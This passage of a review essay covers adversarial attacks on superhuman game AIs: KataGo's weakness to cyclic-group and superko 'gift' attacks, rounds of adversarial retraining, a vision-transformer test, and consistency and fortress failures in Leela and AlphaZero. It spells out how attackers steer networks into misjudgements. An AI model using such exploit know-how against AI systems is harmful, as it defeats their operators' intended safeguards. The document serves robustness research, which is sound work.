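In one possible account, the network has a feature for rings, but its later layers treat that feature as a sign of safety. In another, which is closer to Wu's, the network has no feature for rings, only a running total that comes out too high when the stones form a loop. M4 and K15 would respond to rings in either case, but in the second they would carry only the effects of the miscount. If the second account is correct, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* is right about what is missing.

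Researchers could tell these accounts apart by training a probe to detect rings on a large set of minimal pairs, balanced between living and dead groups and between positions where KataGo is winning and losing. If the probe works equally well across all the pairs, the network probably has a feature for the shape itself. If the probe works only on pairs where KataGo's estimate of the group's safety changes, it is probably detecting the miscount.

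A second probe could test Wu's hypothesis more directly. Researchers would train it to predict the number of liberties of ordinary groups that have at least four, and then apply it to rings. If it predicted about twelve liberties for rings that have six, and about six after one stone had broken them, that would be strong evidence of double counting. If it predicted six in both cases, the error would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in the count of eyes. Any other wrong prediction would be harder to interpret, because the probe itself can also fail on unfamiliar positions.

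Neither probe would show what causes the evaluation. For that, researchers could run the network on a ring but replace its values in M4 and K15 with those from the matching broken ring. They could then calculate

$$R = \frac{v_{\text{patched}} - v_{\text{ring}}}{v_{\text{broken}} - v_{\text{ring}}}$$

where each $v$ is KataGo's estimated chance of winning. Suppose the estimate is 95% for the ring, 5% for the broken ring and 14% after the replacement. Then $R$ is 0.9, so the replacement removes 90% of the error, and most of it must pass through these two channels. An $R$ near zero would mean that the channels make little difference or that the same information reaches the output by another route. Repeating the test at earlier layers could help to find where the error begins.

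*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* attempted to bring this kind of intervention to Go by studying how Leela Zero handles ladders. It found that information about a point on the board tends to stay at that point from layer to layer, which should make it easier to follow the liberties of one group of stones through such a network. Haoxing Du, who studied Leela Zero's policy network, wrote in 2023 that a separate team had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but had not got very far. She still expected that a rough explanation of the cyclic attack would not be hard to find.

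A later paper, *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), compared KataGo's moves with perfect play in endgame puzzles, using strong and weak networks with different amounts of search. It tested KataGo's behaviour rather than its activations.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, investigated which combinations of stones matter to KataGo's value head. They removed stones from a position and measured how the network's estimate $v$, on a log-odds scale, changed. The effect of a combination $S$ is

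$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(x_T)$$

where $x_T$ is the board with only the stones in $T$ left from those under study. For two stones, this is the estimate with both, minus the estimates with each one alone, plus the estimate with neither. The result is zero if the stones contribute independently. The number of boards doubles with every extra stone, so Zhou and colleagues studied ten stones at a time and treated the rest as fixed background. They found that 80–85% of the combinations had almost no effect.

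A ring would suit this method well because it exists only if all its stones are in place. But Zhou and colleagues took their positions from KataGo's self-play games, where large rings hardly ever occur. Removing a stone from a ring also leaves an empty point that can give the group a new liberty, so any change in the estimate could come from the broken ring or from the extra liberty. Recolouring or moving a stone, as in the minimal pairs, can avoid this problem.

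## What happened when KataGo was trained on cyclic positions

If KataGo misjudges rings only because they are rare in its training data, training it on rings should fix the problem. Retraining also tests whether the network learns the general concept, that a ring lives or dies by its liberties and eyes like any other group, or only the examples. If it learns the concept, it should judge unfamiliar rings correctly, but if it learns only the examples, it should fail again when an attacker changes the details.

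### The first cyclic positions

David Wu began retraining KataGo in December 2022, after the attackers had told him about the weakness. He changed the main training run so that about 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. According to Wang and colleagues, he chose the positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent hours adding versions in which the same group had different numbers of liberties, or different numbers of eyes that look false but are real. A network can't get all of these right just by learning that rings are dangerous, because the right answer depends on how many liberties or eyes the group has.

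The original adversary had won every game when KataGo played without search. It won only 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against a May 2023 network that had five months of training on cyclic positions. When that network searched with 1,600 visits a move, the adversary won none of 400 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against retrained networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits (188 wins in 400 games) and 17.5% at 100,000 visits (7 in 40). It still won by capturing rings. In the game they published, the ring had moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

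The extra training lowered the adversary's win rate against the older network from 97% to 56% at 4,096 visits. The training had fitted the adversary to the gaps that remained in the new network, but made it somewhat less skilled at attacking rings in general.

### The networks of December 2023 and May 2024

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the original attack, attacked two later networks. Wu had kept adding cyclic positions as online players found new kinds, and the share of games that started from them had grown to a few tenths of a percent. The first network, from December 2023, had received 3.3 times as much training on cyclic positions as the May 2023 network, and the second, from May 2024, had received 4.7 times as much.

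| Network | Network's visits per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Extra training for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Retuned cyclic | 47% | 1,155 GPU-days |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | Retuned cyclic | 17.5% | same attacker |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift (not cyclic) | 91% | 1,697 GPU-days |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | "Continuous" cyclic | 65% | 1,098 GPU-days |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | "Continuous" cyclic | 27% | same attacker |
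| May 2024 | 4,096 | "Big" cyclic | 75% | 293 GPU-days |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | "Big" cyclic | 56% | same attacker |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network is already superhuman at 64 visits, so even the 512-visit games used a superhuman setting.

The continuous attacker is called that because the researchers kept switching its opponent to KataGo's newest network during training. It nearly always builds the same shape inside the ring. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training on cyclic positions had blocked many other versions of the attack, leaving fewer that could work.

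In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. KataGo had needed several hundred million training steps to learn to resist the original attack, and it learned to resist the continuous attack faster.

The big attacker then beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one of its wins at 65,536 visits. The attacker played around the unfinished ring and on the other side of the board for more than fifty moves, then began to surround KataGo's stones in earnest at about move 129. KataGo lost its last chance to save the ring when it completed it at move 198. The attacker captured the ring at move 233.

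Kellin Pelrine also learned both cyclic attacks from the game records and tried them on the December 2023 network without computer help. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous attack at 512 visits, and succeeded only after he made his decisive threat attack something else as well, so that it looked like a natural move with another purpose. With the big attack, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. A year of training on cyclic positions had made some versions of the attack hard for a person to carry out, but not others.

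### The gift attack

The gift attack depends on the superko rule, not on rings. The version of the rule used here forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

KataGo has one stone inside the adversary's area and adds a second beside it, which gains nothing. The adversary captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo can't capture that stone in return, because this would recreate the board position from before it added its second stone, and the rule forbids repeating a position. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next move to make a second eye for a group that had been dead.

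In one game that *Positional adversarial training* describes, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 206 it first offered two stones, which was harmless in that position. It made similar offers over the following moves. The one at move 344 brought a dead group back to life, and another at move 366 lost KataGo the game.

KataGo's input marks moves that superko forbids, but its recapture becomes illegal only after the adversary captures the stones KataGo offered, so there is nothing to mark when KataGo chooses to offer them. Wu examined the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions in these positions stay the same when he changes the superko rule. He points out that the shape is fairly common in ordinary games, where it is usually harmless, and that the choice of superko rule almost never matters. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from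 those harmless cases.

This resembles the most likely explanation for rings, in which the network relies on a method that works in nearly every game it plays. But the mistake in the gift attack is only two or three moves deep, so a longer search finds it more easily. The attacker's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine could reproduce the attack only against the network without search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. The gift attacker also won no games against the 2022 network, even at four visits. Wu found that the older networks misjudge the same positions, but the attacker had specialised in steering one particular network into them.

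### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's official training used few cyclic games, and a person had to choose their starting positions. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defence, in which the victim played against the attackers. They began with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and alternated between training the victim and the attacker.

In each of nine rounds, the victim played 18% of its training games against a fixed copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. When its results stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the attacker to beat it. The final victim was still clearly superhuman but had lost some strength. The 2022 network won 66% of ordinary games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

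At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, and with at least 16 visits it could typically beat all the earlier attackers too. Tseng and colleagues attribute the wins against earlier attackers to the training data, which still included games from every earlier round. Those wins are therefore weak evidence that the victims had learned a general concept.

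The last attacker, which was new to the final victim, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Like all the others, it captured rings. From round to round, the attackers changed the size and position of the ring and especially the stones inside it. Some built a large inner group, some built a small one, and some left fights inside the ring in which the players capture single stones back and forth. The last attacker settled on a small diamond. Pelrine concludes that these differences hardly matter to a human defender, who can usually just capture the inner group in time.

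The researchers also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate victims. One began from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to attack rings, but still ended up attacking a ring. It won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other began from the finished original adversary and did about the same, winning 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

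The attacker with the 81% win rate uses a shape called a bamboo joint, two parallel pairs of stones with two empty points between them. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, notes that the joint is often efficient in normal games. If the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner plays on the other and the pairs stay connected, as with a bridge in Hex. The attacker lets the victim build a ring containing several of these joints, surrounds it, and then threatens to split one. The victim makes the usual connecting reply, which fills its own last liberty, and loses the whole ring. The victim could have escaped by capturing one of the many stones the attacker had left with a single liberty.

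At 4,096 visits the victim usually avoids this, and the attacker's progress had stalled when its training ended. But the last of the nine attackers wins most games against the victim at 4,096 visits. Neither attacker had trained against a victim using more than 512 visits, and Tseng and colleagues can't fully explain why only one of the attacks carried over to longer searches. The last attacker had used about five times as much computation in total, and it had started from an adversary that already beat KataGo at high visits.

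### A transformer in place of the convolutions

KataGo and the other programs known to lose to cyclic attacks probably all used convolutional networks, and Wu's counting hypothesis relies on this. To test whether convolutions are responsible, Tseng and colleagues trained a program the same way as KataGo but with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small squares and can relate any two of them directly.

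Their strongest transformer had 16 layers and took an estimated 563 GPU-days to train. They judged it to be just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits and above it at 65,536. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on this program, reports that the transformer won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. It lost the other after misplaying a complicated opening known as the flying dagger. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers fixed by adding positions from that opening to the training run.

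The original cyclic adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Such a poor player would normally win no games, so these wins suggest that the transformer had independently developed a similar weakness. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. It also beat a small convolutional program trained for comparison, so the weakness it exploited wasn't peculiar to transformers.

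Counting the original adversary's training, this attack used more than four times as much computation as training the transformer did. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the transformer makes the misjudgement than that an attacker can find it with little computation.

The researchers also built a small cyclic position by hand on an 11×11 board. Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which is about right. At 2,048 visits, it also evaluated the original position correctly, giving White 6.5%.

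Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few more layers would help the transformer, though they don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better. If sixteen layers were too few to follow a whole long ring, they argue, rings on small boards should be easier. But the transformer misjudges the 11×11 position and often loses to the attack on 13×13 boards.

The experiment also doesn't show whether a transformer would learn more from cyclic training than KataGo did. The transformer trained only on its own games, with no cyclic positions added, so its training did as little as the original KataGo's to teach it about rings. Its failure does show that convolutions aren't necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which a network that mixed convolutions with transformer layers was more robust on a set of cyclic positions than a convolutional network of similar size,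 but still vulnerable.

### Self-play as the remaining suspect

Since convolutions are not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining one. Large rings are rare in self-play, and when one appears, the opponent misjudges groups in the same way as the program and has no reason to attack it. Self-play can therefore produce a way of judging groups that works well against the same program but fails against a different opponent.

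The transformer's training history fits this account. Its vulnerability to the cyclic adversary appeared early and showed no sign of decreasing as more training of the same kind improved its ordinary play. The same was true of the small convolutional program.

However, the evidence that self-play causes the weakness comes mostly from ruling out other explanations. Every program in these experiments learned by self-play or something close to it, and nobody trained a strong Go program by a different method to see whether it avoided the weakness. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could also be deep learning more generally. They suggest trying methods that train against a varied population of opponents, or the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego.

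Self-play also explains why the weakness arose better than why it persisted. In almost a fifth of its games during the nine rounds, the victim faced an opponent that attacked its rings. It learned to beat each attacker and then lost to the next. Those games may still have had too little variety, because each new attacker mostly repeated one version of the attack. But a person who understands why one ring died can defend against the other versions without practising each of them, so the networks also seem to generalise poorly from the rings in their training games.

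### Separate patterns or a slowly forming concept

The networks may be learning cyclic patterns one by one, or they may be slowly learning the general concept while successful attacks become harder to find. Much of the evidence fits either explanation.

The repeated defeats by small variations suggest that the learning was piecemeal. So do the results of the last of the nine attackers against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. It won 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, so two networks with different cyclic training shared a gap that neither kind of training had closed.

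But some learning carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Over the first four of the nine rounds, the victims got steadily better at resisting the continuous attacker, which had trained against other networks and played no part in the victims' training. After that, they stopped improving. KataGo's faster recovery from the continuous attack in 2024 may also mean that it had already learned something general that helped, though Wu may have just added more useful positions.

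To say whether attacks are becoming more expensive, we need a measure of cost. Tseng and colleagues define the training-compute robustness of a program $\pi$ in roughly this way:

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\,C(a) : a \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

Here $C(a)$ is the computation needed to train an adversary $a$, which may use no more computation per move than $\pi$ does. $R_{0.5}$ is therefore the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least half its games. Nobody can try every way of training one, so an experiment can only give an upper limit. The big attacker beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits, after 3,671 GPU-days of training, including the training it inherited from earlier adversaries. So $R_{0.5}$ for that network is at most 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of the computation used to train the network.

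*Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary of the study, says that attacks on the defended networks required more training than attacks on undefended KataGo. The GPU-day totals support this. At 4,096 visits, the researchers needed 2,223 GPU-days to beat the 2022 network, 4,476 for the December 2023 network, 3,671 for the May 2024 network, and 7,337 for the final victim of the nine rounds. Each attacker won more than half its games.

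These numbers don't rise steadily, though. The continuous and big attackers both started from the adversary that Wang and colleagues had retuned in 2023, but the big one needed about a quarter as much extra training to beat a network with more cyclic practice. It also did better against the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous attacker. Tseng and colleagues think the continuous attacker had happened on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. If so, it needed so much training more because of bad luck than because of KataGo's defence.

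Wu thinks new versions keep turning up partly because rings vary so much. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with a big eye, a small one or none, and it can contain another ring. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and every group involved can have a different number of liberties. These features combine into an enormous number of situations, and an attacker that finds one weakness gains little by looking for others. Self-play explores ordinary races between large groups fairly well, but Wu thinks too little of what the network learns there transfers to rings.

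Ordinary fights also come in an enormous number of forms, and some are difficult even for professionals. But amateurs can defend against the cyclic attacks without learning all the combinations. A player has to learn them separately only if it hasn't connected rings with what it already knows about other groups. Wu's account therefore supports the view that KataGo learned piecemeal, with some transfer between similar rings.

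Win rates are a poor measure of how far that transfer goes, because an adversary looks for the positions that a network evaluates worst. Suppose retraining reduced the share of cyclic positions that KataGo misevaluates from 50% to 1%. The network would have learned a great deal, but an adversary that could reliably steer games into the remaining 1% would still win most of those games. A better test would train networks on more and more kinds of ring while excluding one kind, such as rings with a large inner group. If errors on the excluded kind fell steadily towards zero, the networks would be learning the concept. If errors levelled off, as the victims' results against the continuous attacker did after four rounds, the networks would be learning mostly individual cases.

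On present evidence, piecemeal learning with limited transfer seems more likely. Either way, the networks of 2023 and 2024 had not learned a robust concept of rings, because an opponent could still choose rings that they evaluated incorrectly.

### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network appears to be the latest one with published results against cyclic attacks, though it wasn't the strongest available even then. KataGo began releasing networks of a larger design that same month, but Tseng and colleagues left them out because running them would have required changes to the attack software.

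KataGo has changed a good deal since then. Its website, KataGo Distributed Training, lists a very strong large network in April 2026 and, on 29 July 2026, the first official release to support transformers. The developers describe the transformer models as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones, and planned to use them for self-play in the main training run once enough contributors had updated their software. Someone may have tested these networks on cyclic positions, but no such tests seem to be widely known.

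The 2024 experiment gives no reason to expect that switching to transformers alone will remove the weakness. The new models could still do better than the transformer in that experiment if their training includes the cyclic positions that Wu collected. Testing this would require training a new adversary against the new networks, because KataGo has already learned to beat several of the existing adversaries.

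## Failures found in superhuman chess networks

To learn whether AlphaZero-style chess networks have gaps like KataGo's, researchers have to identify mistakes by programs that play better than any human. Computers have worked out perfect play for endgames with very few pieces, and *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) measured Leela's errors against it. Perfect play isn't known for fuller boards, so researchers have looked for evaluations that contradict each other and for positions that people understand better than the programs do.

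### Evaluations that contradict each other

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela on pairs of positions that must have the same value. Each check has the form

$$P(x_1, x_2) \implies Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

Here $P$ is a relation between two positions that a person can verify, $f$ is the program's evaluation, and $Q$ is the relation that should then hold between the evaluations. If $P$ holds but $Q$ doesn't, at least one evaluation is wrong, although the check doesn't identify which.

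Leela's evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), so a gap of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Leela searched 400 nodes per position, and a node is roughly equivalent to a "visit" in work on KataGo.

| Check | Why the evaluations should match | Gap above 0.1 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing | 6.1% | 0.09% |
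| Recommended move | Playing the best move should not change the expected result | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | The player has only one legal move | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | White and Black trade places | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

To test board transformations, Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces and no pawns, and recorded the largest gap in evaluation among seven rotations and reflections. Such positions are rare in real games, so errors on them are weak evidence about ordinary play. The other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from games between strong players. In about 120 of these (0.03%), Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move.

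The rate for mirroring is probably low because AlphaZero-style networks usually receive the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a position and its mirror image are almost the same input.

### A recommended move that allows checkmate

In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because White could now checkmate.

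The size of the gap depends on how likely Leela thought a draw was. If $p$ is the chance of winning and $d$ the chance of a draw, the evaluation is

$$q = p - (1 - p - d) = 2p - 1 + d$$

With $p = 0.68$, $q$ is 0.36 if Leela's draw probability is zero and 0.68 if its loss probability is zero. Leela scores each position for the player to move. After the rook move it is White's turn, so the sign of the new score must be reversed before comparing it with $q$. If Leela assigns the checkmate a probability of 1, White's score is 1 and Black's is −1. The gap between Black's scores before and after the move is then at least 1.36, when it should be close to zero.

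Black may still have had a good position with some other move. Leela's estimate for the rook move was wrong, and playing that move would have lost the game against an opponent who saw the reply.

### How search changes the failure rate

More search makes Leela more consistent. For recommended moves, gaps above 0.1 occurred in 32.9% of positions when Leela searched a single node, 7.7% when it searched 100 nodes, 2.6% at 400 and 0.5% at 3,200. Gaps above 0.5 fell from 3.2% at one node to under 0.01% at 3,200. In a post about the study, *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, the researchers estimate that halving the failures takes about four times as much search.

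A reader of the post objected that Leela might not be superhuman with so few nodes. The researchers cited an estimate that a 2021 version has a rating of about 3,000 with 100 nodes, which is higher than any human's. The reader then accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with several hundred nodes. His own copy of Leela solved one of the published examples in a few seconds, after about 12,000 nodes. A different version or a longer search can therefore eliminate individual failures, even if others remain.

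A deliberate search can find failures more often than random sampling does. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that started from random pawnless positions, kept those whose evaluations changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees, and repeatedly combined and altered them. At 1,600 nodes, it found evaluation gaps above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions it tried, compared with 0.05% for random sampling.

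Stockfish 15.1 failed the same checks. Using its neural network and enough search to match Leela's strength, it had gaps above 0.5 in 1.1% of positions on the recommended-move check. Stockfish reports a certain win or loss much more readily than Leela, which inflates its gaps, so this result doesn't mean it is less consistent.

A program can also pass these consistency checks and still be wrong. If KataGo overrates a ring and its mirror image equally, mirroring the board won't expose the error. Comparing KataGo's evaluations from move to move would often reveal the error only when the evaluation collapses just before the capture. The minimal pairs of rings and broken rings were consistency checks too, but researchers could design them only after an adversary had led them to rings.

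### Fortresses

Chess players call a position a fortress if the weaker side can keep the stronger side from making progress. The physicist Roger Penrose published an extreme example to show a difference between human and computer thinking. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's:

```
8  . . . . . . . .
7  p . . . . . . .
6  k p P . . . . .
5  q r p . b . . .
4  r p P . . b . .
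3  p P . . . . b .
2  P . . . K . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White, to move, has a king and four pawns against Black's king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Only Black's bishops have legal moves, and all three are on dark squares, so they can never attack a king on a light square. White draws by moving the king between light squares until the fifty-move rule ends the game. Capturing a rook with a pawn would open the position and lose.

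*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) includes this position in its Penrose set of 53 positions, which contains variations on two Penrose positions, along with other fortresses and blocked positions. A program solves a position if its evaluation after searching is within 0.25 of the correct result, where a loss counts as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. The paper also uses a Challenge set of 15 puzzles, most of which require several correct moves, and three larger collections.

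The version of AlphaZero retrained for the study did as well against Stockfish 8 as the published version had. With 100 million search steps per position, it solved 45.3% of the Penrose set and 30.0% of the Challenge set. A program that called every position a draw would score 87% on the Penrose set, because 46 of its 53 positions are draws according to the published solutions.

Zahavy and colleagues write that humans can solve most of these puzzles, but they didn't test any people. Their claim is plausible for the Penrose position, where a player only has to notice that nothing important can move, but less so for parts of the Challenge set. According to the notes on one puzzle in that set, the solution is hard to reconstruct even for someone who has solved it before.

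### Training on the puzzles

AlphaZero's network can learn these positions. In a second experiment, Zahavy and colleagues used a weaker version that trains in less than a day. They started half of its self-play games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, and the trained network solved 96.2% of the Penrose set and 76.5% of the Challenge set. When they also started games from later points in the puzzles and made the move choices more random, the Challenge score rose to 94.1%.

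The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives two scores for the weaker version on the Penrose set before this training, 3.6% in one table and 40.9% in another. Either way, the network and search could handle nearly all of these positions once they appeared in training.

Zahavy and colleagues also left a whole family of positions out of training, a kind of test that would help with KataGo's rings. When they held out 17 Penrose positions at random, training still included close relatives of many of them, and AlphaZero solved 15. When they held out the position in the diagram and all 16 of its variations, it solved 2, while always answering "draw" would have solved 15. The training positions were also mostly draws, and some used a similar idea, but AlphaZero did not generalize to the new family.

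This is one experiment with a small test set, but the result resembles KataGo's piecemeal learning from cyclic positions.

### A team of different players

Zahavy and colleagues suspected that one AlphaZero misses these positions because it always learns from its own style of game. They trained a team of ten players that share one network, with an extra input that selects the player. Nine of them received a reward for playing differently as well as for winning:

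$$r_i = \lambda\, r_{\text{win}} + (1-\lambda)\left(1 - \left(\frac{\lVert \psi_i - \psi_j \rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^3\right)\phi \cdot (\psi_i - \psi_j)$$

The vector $\phi$ records where the pieces stand in the current position, $\psi_i$ is its average over player $i$'s games, and $j$ is the teammate with the most similar average. While the two averages are closer than $\ell_0$, player $i$ gets extra reward for reaching positions that are typical of its own games and not of its teammate's. Beyond that distance, the extra reward changes sign and makes the players more alike, so that they don't become different by playing badly. The tenth player trained only to win.

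| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Team, one chosen answer | Team, any member correct | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | 45.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Challenge | 30.0% | 42.2% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Lichess | 93.7% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Strategic Test Suite | 97.0% | 97.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The "one chosen answer" column is the fairer comparison with AlphaZero, because a rule uses the search results to pick one player without knowing the solution. Counting a puzzle as solved if any member is correct gives the team ten attempts. In a separate test on the Lichess puzzles, the varied team solved more puzzles than its strongest player did with the same number of repeated searches, so extra attempts don't explain the whole gain.

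Variety during training helps, but on fortresses it helps far less than training on the fortresses themselves. The best team score on the Penrose set is well below what always answering "draw" would achieve.

### Different errors in different programs

Chess programs can have different weaknesses. *Chess AI* (2021) compared Stockfish and Leela on Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composed endgame. Stockfish solved it after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions, while Leela searched the wrong lines and its network missed the potential of a knight sacrifice.

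*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela, playing with a transformer network, built a fortress from a lost position and drew against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish judged itself the equivalent of seven pawns ahead, and its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than a hundred moves. A larger transformer from the same researchers gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and a draw 76.3%. The game shows that a fortress can keep a top program from winning in tournament play, but not how reliably the larger transformer recognises fortresses, because the researchers chose the game to illustrate their network's strengths.

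Most of these results are several years old. Stockfish has since reached version 18, which *PAWN* (2026) lists at a rating of 3,692. Little recent work seems to address systematic errors in the newest Leela or Stockfish networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses similar rotation, mirroring and colour-swap checks, but it tests language models and treats Stockfish as the reference.

### No published winning exploit

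The cyclic attack consistently beats KataGo, but nobody seems to have published a comparable way to beat a superhuman chess program from the opening position. The opponents that Timbers and colleagues trained could exploit only an early, weak chess network. *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks* describes finding an adversarial policy for chess as a remaining goal, which might be reached by starting from positions where Leela's evaluations are inconsistent.

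According to Zahavy and colleagues, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess program, in 2008 by closing the position and offering sacrifices until the program played too aggressively for a win. But Rybka predates AlphaZero by many years, and such wins became rarer as programs improved.

The lack of a known exploit in chess is weak evidence that none exists, because no one appears to have reported an effort as large as the one that produced the attack on KataGo. Chess may also be harder to attack, because many mistakes lose material within a few moves, soon enough for a search to find them, whereas the trap in Go builds slowly.

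The chess results establish that the errors exist, but not that an opponent can bring them about at will. Leela's contradictory evaluations matter in a game only if they lead to a bad move that the opponent can punish. A composed puzzle may never come up in play, and misjudging a fortress usually turns a win into a draw. In Go, by contrast, Wang and colleagues showed that the cyclic adversary reliably steers KataGo into one kind of mistake.

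### Failures that involve decoded concepts

Most contradictory evaluations can't be traced to a concept, because the checks compare only one number per position. The rook move to e8 is a partial exception, since it allowed White to go for checkmate. McGrath and colleagues decoded mate threats from AlphaZero, but their concept covers only checkmate on the next move, and Fluri and colleagues tested Leela instead. The rook move would count against Leela's grasp of this concept only if it let White checkmate on the next move.

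Fortresses are more directly relevant to material, another concept that probes decoded from AlphaZero. In the Penrose position, Black's extra pieces are worthless because they can't get out, but AlphaZero's search still predicted a loss for White. Notes on the puzzles report a similar result from a web version of Stockfish running below full strength. It evaluated the position as a draw when Black had one bishop, but not when Black had two, although the second bishop changes nothing.

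AlphaZero's error on fortresses looks like a failure to detect when material stops mattering, which a network could make even if it counted the pieces perfectly. But nobody has shown that material causes the error. Researchers could test this by weakening the material direction in AlphaZero's activations. They would check whether its evaluations of fortresses move towards a draw while its evaluations of ordinary positions with the same material change in the usual way.

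## Why probes can miss such a failure, and what it says about understanding

The attack on KataGo made it harder to argue that game-playing programs must understand their games and that their understanding should hold up in any position. That argument had been easy to make because the programs beat every human and researchers can decode human concepts from a network of the same kind.

The post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes similar reasoning. Its writer had been certain that such strong programs had robustly learned the concepts of liberties, living groups and dead groups, because these are basic to Go and the game has few others.

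McGrath and colleagues did not draw this conclusion. They concluded that probes can recover many human concepts from AlphaZero's activations and that a closer look would probably find more. They also wrote that their results fall far short of a complete understanding of the system, and that a high probe score is only a proxy for the network having a concept.

KataGo's losses in Go can't show that AlphaZero misunderstands any particular chess concept, because these probes examined AlphaZero in chess. The losses do show that a program can be superhuman without being robust, so the argument for understanding depends on how much evidence the probes add beyond playing strength.

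### Why strong play looked like enough

There were good reasons to expect a superhuman Go program to be robust. Wang and colleagues point out that in self-play a program always faces an opponent that is trying to beat it, which resembles adversarial training. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues also cite Czarnecki and colleagues, who argue that circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger.

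The proof covers idealised procedures, which KataGo's training only approximates. In practice, KataGo trained against a copy of itself that misjudged the same groups. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs can beat KataGo, which is a counterexample to the idea that results stop being circular among strong players.

Probe scores could still supply the missing evidence of robust understanding, but only if a program with a gap would tend to score worse. We can check this by considering how a program that misjudges every ring would score.

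### Concepts that nobody listed

Such a failure would not lower a network's probe scores if none of the probes concerned rings or the safety of groups. McGrath and colleagues warn that their method can miss anything that isn't on their list of concepts.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) took its list of Go concepts from human commentary instead. The study collected 10,000 annotated games and fitted linear probes to predict Go terms from the activations of policy networks. This approach can include concepts that are hard to write as a formula, such as "shape", which is roughly how well a player's stones work together. But it is limited to concepts that commentators have words for, and players have little need for a special word for a ring because they judge it the way they judge any other group.

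*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) raises a similar concern, arguing that people need new words to understand AI systems because mache concepts differ from human ones. Its examples include AlphaGo's move 37 and AlphaZero's new chess concepts, which were unfamiliar to people. Rings are the reverse case, since the concept missing from the machine is one that people already have. Researchers needed the term "cyclic group" mainly to describe where Go programs go wrong. A list of concepts taken from human vocabulary can therefore leave out those that people find too obvious to name.

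A probe for whether a group is safe could expose the problem even if the researchers hadn't listed rings as a concept to look for, because it would also apply to ring-shaped groups. Whether it did would depend on which positions they tested.

### Three rings in 30,000 positions

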